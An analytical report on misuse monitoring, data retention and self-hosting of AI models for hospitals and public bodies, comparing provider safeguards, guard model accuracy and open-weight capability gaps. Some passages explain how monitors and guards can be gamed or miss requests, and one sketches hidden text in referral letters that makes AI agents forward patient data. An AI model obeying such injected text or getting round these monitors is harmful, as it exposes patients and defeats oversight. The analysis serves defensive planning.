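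Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. Bloomberg had reported the plan the day after OpenAI's preview. Anthropic had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including healthcare and public sector organisations, so the work must have started before OpenAI's announcement. Even so, OpenAI's offer probably made the June rule harder to defend.

Anthropic retreated on where the text is stored after pressure from businesses, according to Willing (2026), but customers still have to store text that Anthropic's systems can monitor, the technology news site The Stack reported. The headline of Willing's article, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, therefore overstates the change.

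Until the new system was ready, eligible organisations could use Fable 5 and 5.1, and later 5.2, with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic's usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement still applied, and the company could withdraw the offer. For these customers, Anthropic had waived a safeguard it had called essential less than a month earlier. It may have judged that the organisations it selected posed little risk, but criminals can still steal a trustworthy customer's credentials, and Anthropic itself gave credential theft as a reason for monitoring.

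The replacement was only partly available by December. On November 23, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Pogorelec (2026) described the release in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* as a public beta for eligible organisations. It covered Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and the version of Anthropic's platform on Amazon's cloud, but not yet Microsoft's Foundry. In late November, OpenAI's documentation listed zero data retention with Private Safety Processing as an option for customers who set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements.

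A hospital that wanted Fable 5.2 in December could therefore accept 30 days of retention, or ask Anthropic whether it qualified for the beta or the temporary exemption. If it insisted on zero retention and did not qualify, it had to use an older Claude model or another provider's model. Safety monitoring can thus leave an institution with a less capable model even if it has no objection to hosted models.

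### Who holds the text, the keys and the alerts

In both new systems, the provider's software reads stored requests, looks for patterns and raises an alert. The systems differ mainly in storage and in what information reaches the provider.

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, in its own cloud account |
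| Who holds the keys | The customer, if OpenAI stores the text | The customer, if it chooses this option |
| What the customer receives | A full alert | A "Safety Case" without prompts or responses |
| What the provider's staff receive | The category and severity of the alert | No conversation content |
| Who reviews the text | The customer | The customer |

OpenAI uses the category and severity to decide whether to act against an account. The customer investigates with its own records and can share relevant text with OpenAI to appeal or help with an investigation. Anthropic sends its alerts to the customer, which can feed them into its existing security software. The alerts cover signs of offensive cyber or biological work and of stolen credentials. They can also cover AI agents that exceed their users' instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database.

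Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options in Anthropic's system, so customers have to check which ones they have turned on. A hospital that turned on only customer-owned storage could have its logs in its own account while still allowing some human review at Anthropic. On Bedrock and in the Google-managed version, the cloud company operates the safeguards, and the data stay in that company's environment. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays the cloud company for storage and each time the data are read or written.

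OpenAI scans images and files when customers upload them. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material, the company keeps the image for manual review, even under zero data retention. American law requires OpenAI and other providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. A children's hospital may have legitimate photographs of injuries or intimate examinations, and a classifier could mistake one for abuse. An employee or contractor of the provider might then see an image that the hospital expected to keep private. A hospital should settle this issue before it sends clinical photographs to any hosted model. This image review does not apply to discharge letters that contain only text.

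Legal duties can also lengthen retention. In 2025 the court in *The New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their data. Anthropic deletes retained text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged the text or the law requires the company to keep it. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic's general policy lets it keep flagged content for up to two years.

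### Whether an alert without the text is enough

Supporters of these systems can cite Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who observes in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that security teams have worked with derived indicators for a generation. A provider can stop a suspicious account without reading its conversations, much as a bank can block a stolen card because of unusual payments without knowing what the thief bought.

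The customer may also be better able to judge the alert. If a university's microbiologist asks a series of questions about a dangerous bacterium, a colleague can check whether they are part of an approved project. A reviewer at Anthropic would have the full conversation but would probably know nothing about the project. The customer's reviewer may have legal permission to read any patient files in the conversation.

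Gogia considers verification the hard part, because a provider that can't see the text can't tell a false alarm from a real one. In the earlier calculation, about 98 of every 99 accounts with the suspicious pattern were innocent. If a customer doesn't answer, the provider has to choose between suspending many legitimate users and leaving an attacker active. Gogia also warns that zero retention shifts the work of investigation to the customer.

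Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers now have to staff the queue of alerts. Some customers cannot do this. A large university hospital may already have a security team on duty around the clock, but a small regional hospital may not, and a primary school almost certainly does not. Without such a team, an alert about a stolen key could go unread until Monday while the thief continues to use the model.

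The arrangement works worst when the customer is the attacker. A criminal company could set up its own storage, receive every alert and learn which requests trigger them. A dishonest administrator who manages a hospital's alerts could learn the same thing. Approval procedures reduce the risk from criminal companies but not from dishonest administrators. OpenAI still receives the category and severity of each alert, so it can act without the customer's cooperation.

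Separate log stores may also hide connections between customers. If an attacker steals credentials from four hospitals and uses each set for a few requests, each hospital's log may contain too little evidence to reveal the attack. A provider with a central log could link the requests. If customers hold the logs, the provider would probably have to compare alerts or summaries, and some suspicious activity might be too weak to trigger an alert. Anthropic also promises not to train its classifiers on the stored text, which protects patients but makes it harder to learn from new attacks.

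An alert without the text is probably enough for an honest institution with a competent security team. It is much weaker than central retention against a dishonest customer or an attack that involves several customers. But if retention drives institutions away, the provider cannot monitor their requests at all. Providers could make alerts without text more effective by requiring each customer to name a contact who answers serious alerts within a fixed time. If nobody answered, the provider could suspend access, and the customer could restore it by sharing the relevant passages.

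### Customer-held logs and foreign access

An institution that holds its own logs in a data centre in the right territory can satisfy a rule about storage, but not necessarily one about processing, because the provider's software may read the logs elsewhere. A hospital under a strict localisation law would need the provider to promise where monitoring takes place, as well as where storage and inference do.

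A rule against foreign legal access is harder to satisfy. The best argument for customer-held logs is that the provider has no copy of old text to hand over. If an American court ordered Anthropic to produce last month's discharge letters from a German hospital, Anthropic could answer that only the hospital had them. The hospital could also withdraw Anthropic's access to the logs and check its own records to see who had read them.

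This protection has several gaps. The beta stores the logs with Amazon or Google, American companies that the CLOUD Act covers. Encryption helps if only the hospital controls the keys, but less if the company storing the logs can also use them. On Bedrock, Amazon runs the model and the monitoring as well as the storage.

Both systems also rely on software that can decrypt the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that a promise to keep employees away from data does not keep the company's systems away from it. A court might decide that a company with permanent automated access has "control" of the logs under the CLOUD Act, or that the customer controls them. According to the article, neither company had explained whether someone suing it could obtain logs from a customer's server, and neither had published an independent audit of its design.

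Confidential computing could strengthen the argument for customer-held logs, because the customer could check which version of the monitoring software was running before releasing a key. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads an OpenAI team that builds private infrastructure, argues for this approach in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Tetali considers it a stronger guarantee than a policy alone, but lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems.

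Customer-held logs can increase exposure compared with ordinary zero data retention. Ordinary zero retention leaves no stored conversations for anyone to demand, apart from the exceptions, but detecting misuse across sessions requires keeping a rolling window of them. The hospital is better protected from misuse but must guard a new collection of sensitive text.

Under the GDPR, the purpose of the monitoring also matters. In the Chromebook case, the Danish regulator accepted keeping the service secure as a purpose, and detecting stolen passwords fits that well. Scanning patients' letters for signs of biological weapons work fits less obviously, because it aims to protect the public rather than the hospital's service. A European hospital's contract should state what the monitoring is for and who decides its purpose.

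A provider outside American jurisdiction could keep central logs and employ local reviewers without exposing either to American orders. But it would have fewer customers to spread the cost over, and would probably see fewer attacks to learn from.

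## Misuse detection when the institution runs the model

When an institution runs a model on its own machines, no provider sees the requests. The institution loses the classifiers that a provider's specialist team maintains, and its requests can't be compared with those of other customers. No outsider can suspend an account or publish a threat report about misuse on the server. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare and government bodies, and extort them. The developer of an open-weight model could not have written that report about a copy running on someone else's server.

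*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict what models do during inference, and finds that commercial technology for fifteen of them is already in use. The ratings are based on evidence from four vendors, and Ansari concludes that they hold only if whoever runs the model cooperates. A hospital that self-hosts can run classifiers, keep logs and close accounts itself, but nobody can make a dishonest operator do so. A self-hosted model still refuses what it was trained to refuse, but anyone who has the weights can remove such safeguards.

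### Who would notice five kinds of misuse

| Case | Hosted, default logs | Hosted, zero data retention | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest employee | Institution | Institution | Institution |
| Stolen credentials | Provider or institution | Institution, sometimes provider | Institution |
| Student | Provider or university | Provider, if one request is enough | University, if it checks or logs requests |
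| Agent outside its task | Provider or institution | Mostly institution | Institution |
| Server open to the internet | Does not arise for the institution | Does not arise for the institution | Often nobody |

A hospital clerk might ask a model to summarise a neighbour's file, or to alter a doctor's note to support a false insurance claim. The first request looks to a provider like thousands of legitimate ones. The provider's safeguards may not stop the second either. *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails* (Yadav and Yadav, 2026) found that several families of commercial models rarely refused to manipulate medical notes.

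The hospital has better evidence than the provider, because its record system logs who opened which file. Software can look for a reason for each access, such as an appointment in the clerk's department. In 2011 Fabbri and LeFevre showed that explanations of this kind could account for over 94 percent of accesses, according to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026). At a hospital with 50,000 accesses a day, that could still leave almost 3,000 unexplained, too many to investigate one by one. The check works the same way with a hosted model, so the hospital loses little ability to detect misuse by self-hosting. Misuse by an administrator who can edit the model server's logs is harder to detect, so the hospital should send a copy of those logs to a system the administrator does not control.

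A stolen key for a hosted service usually works from anywhere in the world. Even under zero data retention, the provider may notice the change in use, and the hospital may notice it on the bill. A self-hosted server inside the hospital's network is harder to abuse because the thief first has to get into the network. But a thief who gets in generates no bill, and the server has spare capacity at night, so nobody will notice the extra requests unless the hospital watches for unusual times and volumes.

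A student might use a university's service to write fraudulent emails. If the university runs the service, it can trace the request to a named account and find out whether the emails are for a course on computer security. To do this, it needs either a classifier that checks requests as they arrive or a log of what students typed. A service like Chat AI keeps no chat histories, so it would need the classifier. A student caught by the university or an outside provider can still move to another service or run a small open-weight model on a laptop. Detection therefore protects the university's systems and reputation more than it protects the public.

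An agent is a program in which a model takes actions, such as booking appointments or changing records. A provider can see the commands the model issues but often can't tell whether a nurse approved them. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes two measures that an institution can calculate from its own logs. One is how often an agent carries out a high-impact action with no recorded approval. The other is how soon people reverse its actions, since a series of quick reversals suggests the agent is malfunctioning or someone is exploiting it.

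Limiting what the agent can do is better still. An agent that drafts discharge letters has to read one patient's record, but it does not need permission to delete records or send email. Such limits work with both hosted and self-hosted models, even when nobody is monitoring the agent.

### Servers left open to the internet

Many people run open-weight models with Ollama, a free program whose API has no built-in login. An ordinary installation accepts requests only from the same machine, but a common packaged version and the setup described in many tutorials also accept requests from the network, which can mean the whole internet if there is no firewall. A stranger can then use the model at the owner's expense, and can often delete or replace it.

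In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned all public IPv4 addresses, the older and more common type of internet address, every day from February 2025 to February 2026. They counted an address as exposed if it returned a valid Ollama response, and they sent no prompts. On the last day they found 16,059 exposed addresses, 53 percent more than on the first. Over the year they found 152,137, of which 26 percent appeared on only one day and 10 percent on at least 90 days.

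Few owners seemed to maintain these servers. For each of five known security flaws, the team tracked the addresses running software that predated the fix. By the end of the study, at most 2.9 percent of them had upgraded. The true share is probably higher, because a cloud machine that restarts with new software may also get a new address, and the study would count the old one as gone. Still, the most common version over the year was 0.1.33, which dates from 2024 and lacks the fix for a serious flaw.

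Other counts are much higher. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found 320,102 public services on April 20, 2025, including 155,423 that used Ollama. Xu and colleagues' daily count peaked five days later at only 16,821, most likely because a search engine keeps listing servers after they disappear. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security research team SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) and other outlets reported that figure in January, but it is a cumulative total, and the number open on any one day is probably closer to a tenth of it.

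The danger depends heavily on the choice of software. Hou and colleagues sent requests without a login to samples of the services they had found. Responses came from 309 of 384 Ollama servers (80 percent), but from only 2 of 381 servers with Open WebUI, a chat page that people often put in front of Ollama. A hospital can avoid most of the danger by keeping the model on a private network and requiring a login for any outside access.

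None of these studies shows how many of the servers belong to hospitals, public bodies or schools. A hospital's main data centre normally has a firewall, so a research group's rented machine is more likely to be exposed. SentinelLABS found some exposed hosts on academic networks, but it could not classify between 16 and 19 percent of hosts, depending on the method. The insecurestack newsletter *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* counted about 7,600 exposed hosts in the EU in April 2026. The unnamed researcher who wrote it points out that nobody can tell from outside whether such a server is a student's project or handles customer data for a regulated company. A person who finds an open server may therefore be able to warn only the cloud company that rents it out.

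SC Media reports that Pillar Security found a criminal campaign, called Operation Bizarre Bazaar, that targeted exposed model servers. SentinelLABS considers servers connected to other software the most dangerous, because a stranger could use the model to search internal documents or run commands. In its scans, 48 percent of hosts advertised that their models could call outside tools, though the owners may not have connected any.

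### Accounts, logs and the people who read them

Named accounts are the cheapest local control, and they let the institution trace each log entry to a person. They fail where staff share a login on a busy computer. The institution also has to tell people about the logging. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a hospital tool for searching patient records. All Scout users accept an agreement that the hospital will log their use for purposes that include safety monitoring. Scout appears to use OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud, so a hospital can keep its own logs without hosting the model. In Germany, staff representatives generally have a say over systems that can monitor employees.

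To reconstruct what happened, investigators need the log of prompts, the version of the model that was running, the instructions the hospital had given it, and the documents it had retrieved. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that organisations often scatter this information across configuration files, technical logs and emails. A self-hosting institution controls all of these records and could keep them in one place, whereas a provider's customer cannot record changes the provider does not disclose.

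Most large institutions already have software that collects security alerts from their computers, and they can add the model server to it, but someone still has to read the alerts. A small hospital without enough staff to review alerts from Anthropic would have the same problem with its own, and if it self-hosts, it must also decide what should trigger an alert.

### How accurate guard models are

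Guard models are the nearest local substitute for a provider's classifiers. These separate models, often small enough to run on one GPU, classify prompts or outputs as permitted or harmful. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested three guard models and a hosted moderation model from OpenAI on 1,100 harmful medical queries and 1,000 harmless questions from an American medical licensing exam.

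| Model | Harmful queries blocked, of 1,100 | Harmless questions blocked, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 1,085 | 74 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (3B) | 1,063 | 38 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 1,044 | 53 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 506 | 2 |

Because misuse is rare, the local guards' higher detection rates come with many false alerts. Suppose a hospital's staff send 10,000 requests a month, of which 10 are harmful. At these rates, Granite Guardian would catch nearly all 10 but also block about 380 harmless requests, so only about one alert in 40 would be genuine. OpenAI's model would catch four or five and block about 20 harmless requests, so about one alert in five would be genuine. If the hospital used Granite Guardian to block requests automatically, it would interrupt its staff about a dozen times a day. Letting flagged requests through and having someone review them later would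 work better, but harmful answers would reach users before the review.

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the test. *Exstill* (2026), a paper that promotes a competing guard, compared several models on 72,229 items from 21 public benchmarks in six languages. Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8 percent of the harmless items, while Alibaba's two Qwen3Guard models and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard flagged between 17.8 and 29.2 percent of them. However, Llama Guard 4 was much worse than the leading guards at recognising harmful items. Benchmarks often include harmless items that resemble harmful ones, so the false-alarm rates on a hospital ward would probably be lower.

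Guards also do worse on material that differs from their tests. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard correctly classified 91 percent of 1,300 published prompts but only 34 percent of 145 new ones. The new set was small and this guard had the largest drop, but it also had the highest overall score, so a hospital choosing by that score would have picked it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested guards when software added retrieved documents to a prompt, as a hospital's software might add its guidelines. The added text changed the guards' verdicts on prompts in 10.9 percent of cases on average, mostly for the worse.

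A guard adds protection only when it blocks a harmful request that the main model would have answered, and the most worrying result concerns these requests. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) put 647 harmful requests, in blunter and less explicit versions, to Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google with 31 billion parameters. Karne set four guards to flag 1 percent of ordinary chats. Among the least explicit requests that Gemma answered, the guards caught between 4 and 55 percent. Combining two guards hardly helped at the same rate of false alarms, because they tended to miss the same requests. Retraining one guard on more varied wording raised the share it caught from about a quarter to 89 percent, so retraining can partly fix the weakness, but few hospitals could do it themselves.

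These results do not prove that a provider's monitoring is better. Karne found the same weakness in monitors that read a model's internal activity, a type some providers use. But a hospital that runs its own model has to update its guard itself.

A hospital should also test the main model. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6 percent of the harmful medical queries, while one medical version of it gave unsafe answers to 61.2 percent. A hospital that chose the medical version for its vocabulary would depend much more on its guard model.

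### Whether residency law increases misuse

When a hospital downloads open model weights, outsiders gain no new ability, because a criminal who wants an unmonitored model can already download the same weights. Critics of self-hosting could argue that residency law increases misuse by moving institutions from monitored services to unmonitored servers. That argument depends on marginal risk, the harm that would not have happened otherwise.

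When an institution runs its own model, insiders who want to misuse it gain a little, because an employee or student who would have triggered a provider's alert may now go unnoticed. A determined insider could already use a private laptop, however. If the institution leaves its server open, outsiders get free computing power and their activity appears to come from a respectable address, as SentinelLABS describes. These advantages make spam and fraud cheaper and harder to trace, but criminals can also get them in other ways, such as renting machines with a stolen card.

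Regulated buyers could also affect which models are released openly. If ministries and hospitals want models they can run themselves, developers have a commercial reason to publish more capable weights, and a government's approval makes open release look responsible. Anyone can then download those weights, including people who would misuse them. This argument is stronger than the one about a single hospital's choice because it concerns models that might otherwise have stayed closed.

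The argument is plausible for Mistral, which sells to European governments and companies that want control of their systems, and for Apertus, which Swiss public institutions built. It is weaker for Meta and DeepSeek, since a hospital that downloads Llama or R1 pays the developer nothing. Even where regulated demand matters, residency law is only one source of it, because most of these laws permit hosted models. These laws therefore probably have little effect on misuse through new releases, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

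### An attack on fifty institutions

Supporters of self-hosting can reply that an institution knows its users better than any provider. A hospital, for example, knows which doctors are on duty and which patients they treat. In the cases of the dishonest employee and the student, this knowledge is more useful than a provider's classifier.

An institution's own monitoring helps much less when an outsider attacks many institutions at once. For example, someone might send fifty hospitals the same referral letter, with hidden text meant to make any AI agent that reads it forward patient data. A provider with central logs could connect the letters, but each self-hosting hospital sees only one odd letter and may mistake the agent's behaviour for a fault.

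Suppose each of fifty hospitals has an independent 5 percent chance of recognising the same attack. The chance that at least one recognises it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. If any hospital that recognises the attack warns the rest in time, each hospital's chance of knowing about it rises from 5 percent to about 92 percent.

Organisations that pass on such warnings already exist. Health-ISAC circulates information about cyberattacks among health organisations, and REN-ISAC does the same for universities and research bodies. The EU's NIS2 directive also encourages voluntary sharing, separately from its incident-reporting duties. A hospital could share the sender's address, a description of the attack and a digital fingerprint of the hidden text without revealing any patient data. However, an exact fingerprint no longer matches if the attacker changes a word, and a hospital may hesitate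 to share longer extracts if they come from a patient's letter. Warnings also arrive too late for the first victims and don't help an institution that has nobody to act on them.

A shared domestic service could restore some of the comparison across institutions that is lost when each runs its own server. GWDG serves hundreds of institutions and ITZBund serves many federal agencies, so either could in principle recognise the same attack on several of them without involving a foreign provider. GWDG would first have to decide whether to keep some record of suspicious requests, and keeping one would weaken the privacy that *Chat AI* promises its users.

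## The capability gap and what it means where errors are costly

An institution that runs its own model usually gets a weaker one than it could buy from a provider. This capability gap has three parts. The release gap is between the best closed model and the best open-weight one. The hardware gap is between the best open-weight model and the one an institution can afford to run. The ageing gap develops later, as better models come out while the institution keeps using the same one. Reports that open models have nearly caught up concern only the release gap, which was the smallest of the three for an ordinary hospital for much of 2026.

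### The release gap

Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks the release gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. The blogger scaling01 (2026) explains the method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Each benchmark has a difficulty D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 percent, and a slope s, which describes how quickly scores rise around that point. A model with capability C should score about 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))). Epoch fits C, D and s to all the known scores, so it can rate models that have results on only some of the benchmarks. On this scale, GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130.

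In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Its *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of about three months for October 2025 and longer lags for some skills.

The size of the capability gap depends heavily on the test. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, scaling01 found that it was less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis Index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agents and short coding problems. On the ECI it was about five months behind, partly because it did badly at hard mathematics, where the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro still beat it.

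Longer tasks may also widen the gap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept up with closed models four months older on the short tasks, but on the long attack it kept up only with one nearly seven months older. This may be relevant to hospitals because an administrative agent also has to follow a plan over many steps. However, AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities, and it can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or persistence. CAISI, the American counterpart, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

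Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) is more optimistic. It uses data from METR, an independent evaluator, on how long a task can take a person before a model fails at it half the time. It concludes that either kind of model is good enough for tasks under eight hours. That may be fair for software, where a programmer can run the code and try again, but a success rate of one half is useless for a medication list.

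| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, first months of 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best available | 4 months |
| ECI, July 2026 (scaling01) | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Index, July 2026 (scaling01) | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Task length, September 2026 (Mozilla) | Best available | 4.4 months |
| Hacking, mid-2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
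| Photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best available | About 7 months |

In the first half of 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly eight to ten months on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, compared with four to six months on public ones. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, and this seems to raise the scores of open-weight models more than those of closed ones. Faulty hosting may explain part of the difference, because testers with secret questions often run open-weight models through outside companies, and a badly configured server lowers a model's score. The longer lag is probably the better guide for a hospital, because developers have not trained on its letters and its own server could be badly configured too.

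On September 1, Epoch AI rated Kimi K3 at 157.3 and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, a gap of about 5 points. In November, Epoch's newsletter gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, nearly 17 points above Kimi K3's September rating. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro has probably narrowed that gap. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, level with the frontier in early September, before Fable 5.2 existed.

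An institution that is not allowed to use Chinese-made models has a wider release gap. Until October 2026, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models were better than any Western one, according to Lambert (2026) in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. Meta's Muse Spark Open then roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese models. Raschka puts Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, 177 days behind the frontier, nearly three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

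### Why 8 points can mean four months or seven

Epoch calculates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months, but Epoch gives the lag as four months.

The four-month figure comes from finding when a closed model first reached the score of a new open-weight model and counting the time between the two releases. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which Epoch rates at 151.0, on April 20, 2026. The first closed model to pass that score was Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. On the day Kimi K2.6 came out, the best closed model was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 7.6 points higher. At 14 points a year, that is six and a half months of progress. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 10.7 points, or about nine months of progress, but left the lag by release dates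 at five months.

The difference arises partly because progress comes in jumps. Epoch's trend line reaches 151 points at the end of August 2025, but no closed model passed that score until Gemini 3 Pro in November. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro's release shortens the lag by eleven weeks. The other reason is that closed models had recently improved faster than their average. From Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, they gained 8.7 points in about five months, a rate of 20 points a year. At that rate, 8 points take less than five months.

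The lag by release dates is how old a hosted model would have to be to match the best open-weight one. A hospital choosing today needs to know how much better the current hosted model is, so the gap in points is more useful to it. Neither figure is a forecast of how long an institution would have to wait for an open-weight model as good as today's best closed one. In July, scaling01 made such a forecast for Claude Mythos Preview, expecting Chinese models to match it in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it in April 2026.

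### The hardware gap

At 4 bits per parameter, a common level of compression, a model's weights take up half a gigabyte per billion parameters, a quarter of what they need at 16 bits. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 1,400 gigabytes, or 18 GPUs like the single 80-gigabyte one at the Magdeburg hospital. A model with 120 billion parameters needs 60 gigabytes, so it fits on that one GPU and leaves 20 gigabytes for the text being processed.

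| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | ECI, September 2026 | First closed model to score as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 billion | 1,400 GB | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 |
| Qwen 3.5 (hosted version rated) | 397 billion | 199 GB | 147.2 | o3-pro, June 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 60 GB | 140.7 | o1, December 2024 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 35 billion | 18 GB | 145.0 | o3, April 2025 |
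| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 16 GB | 142.4 | o1, December 2024 |

Many open-weight models use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster, but the machine still has to hold all the parameters in memory.

On September 1 the hardware gap between Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.6 35B was 12 points, more than twice the release gap, and the hardware gap between Kimi K3 and gpt-oss-120b was nearly 17. Epoch's ratings of small models can be off by 3 points or more, so the order of the last three rows is uncertain. Still, Qwen 3.6 35B needs less than a third of the memory of gpt-oss-120b and probably performs better, because it is eight months newer. A hospital with one GPU may gain more by replacing its model than by buying a second GPU.

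In August 2025 Epoch estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year. Qwen 3.6 35B, released in April 2026, roughly fits this pattern. It has a slightly higher rating than the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google released at the end of March 2025.

A model needs memory for its prompt as well as its weights. In *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, Leitch (2026) ran large open-weight models on an Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, using two different programs. Prompts of 80,000 tokens or more crashed the machine under one of them. A patient with a long history could easily have a file of that length. Compressing the weights caused fewer problems than long prompts did. Qwen 3.5 solved 64 percent of one set of tests at 4 bits and 62 percent at 6 bits, a difference of one test.

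A shared service can narrow the hardware gap. Most hospitals cannot afford eighteen GPUs, but a national computing centre such as GWDG could reserve them for one large model and spread the cost over hundreds of institutions. Those institutions would not be self-hosting in the strict sense. An institution that runs a model on its own hardware therefore has to accept a less capable model as well as the expense.

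### A year in service

If the best closed models keep gaining 14 points a year, an institution falls another 14 points behind each year it keeps the same model. Magdeburg launched its platform in March 2025 with Llama 3.2 90B, which Meta had released the previous September. Epoch rates that model at 125.7, slightly below the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The best closed model at the time of the launch, o1, was 17 points higher. If the hospital had kept the same model until September 2026, the gap would have grown to 37 points.

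The three gaps add up. A hospital that installed Qwen 3.6 35B on September 1, 2026, started about 17 points behind Fable 5. If it keeps the model for a year and closed models improve at their average rate, it will be about 31 points behind the best closed model, which is more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Customers of hosted models can also fall behind. New models become available late in the Emirates, so a Dubai hospital that needs inference there could get no OpenAI model stronger than GPT-5.5 in November. GPT-5.5 is 1.3 points above Kimi K3, but it is still almost 14 points above Qwen 3.6 35B, which the hospital could more realistically run itself.

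### Hosted and local models on the same tasks

A hospital cannot work out from index points how many of its letters will contain an error. Studies that test hosted and local models on the same work give a better indication, but the models are usually out of date by the time a journal publishes the results.

*Promising performance of locally deployed large language models* (Lanter, Masel and colleagues, 2026) compared two hosted models with two run on the hospital's own system, using 20 questions of the kind patients ask after orthopaedic operations, written by surgeons in Zurich. Four doctors rated the answers for qualities such as accuracy, clarity and safety without knowing which model had written them. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, the hosted models scored 0.949 (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) and 0.937 (GPT-5). Of the local models, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.873 and the larger version of Apertus, Switzerland's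 public model, scored 0.693.

The two local models differed by 0.180, more than twice the gap between gpt-oss-120b and Claude. At least one reviewer found harmful content in 9 of the 20 answers from Apertus and invented content in 11. The other three models had almost none of either. Lanter and colleagues suggest that Apertus did badly because it lacked specialised training in orthopaedics, but gpt-oss-120b also lacked that training. A more likely lesson is that an institution that picks a model for its public origin should test it especially carefully.

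All four of the study's reviewers were among its authors, and one had helped to write the questions. Twenty answers are enough to identify a model that often gives dangerous advice, but too few to show that a model is safe. A model that gave no harmful answers in 20 could still have a true harmful-answer rate of up to 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To distinguish a model that makes serious errors in 3 percent of letters from one that makes them in 2 percent, a hospital would need to check about 3,800 letters from each.

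A larger study, *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026), tested the two models on mistakes in radiology reports. The team made four versions of each of 256 real reports, each with a different kind of mistake. GPT-4.1 detected 66.5 percent of the 1,024 mistakes, and Llama 3.3 70B detected 54.0 percent. Some of the mistakes moved a finding to the wrong place in the body, which can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side. In MRI reports, GPT-4.1 detected 49 percent of these and Llama detected 34 percent.

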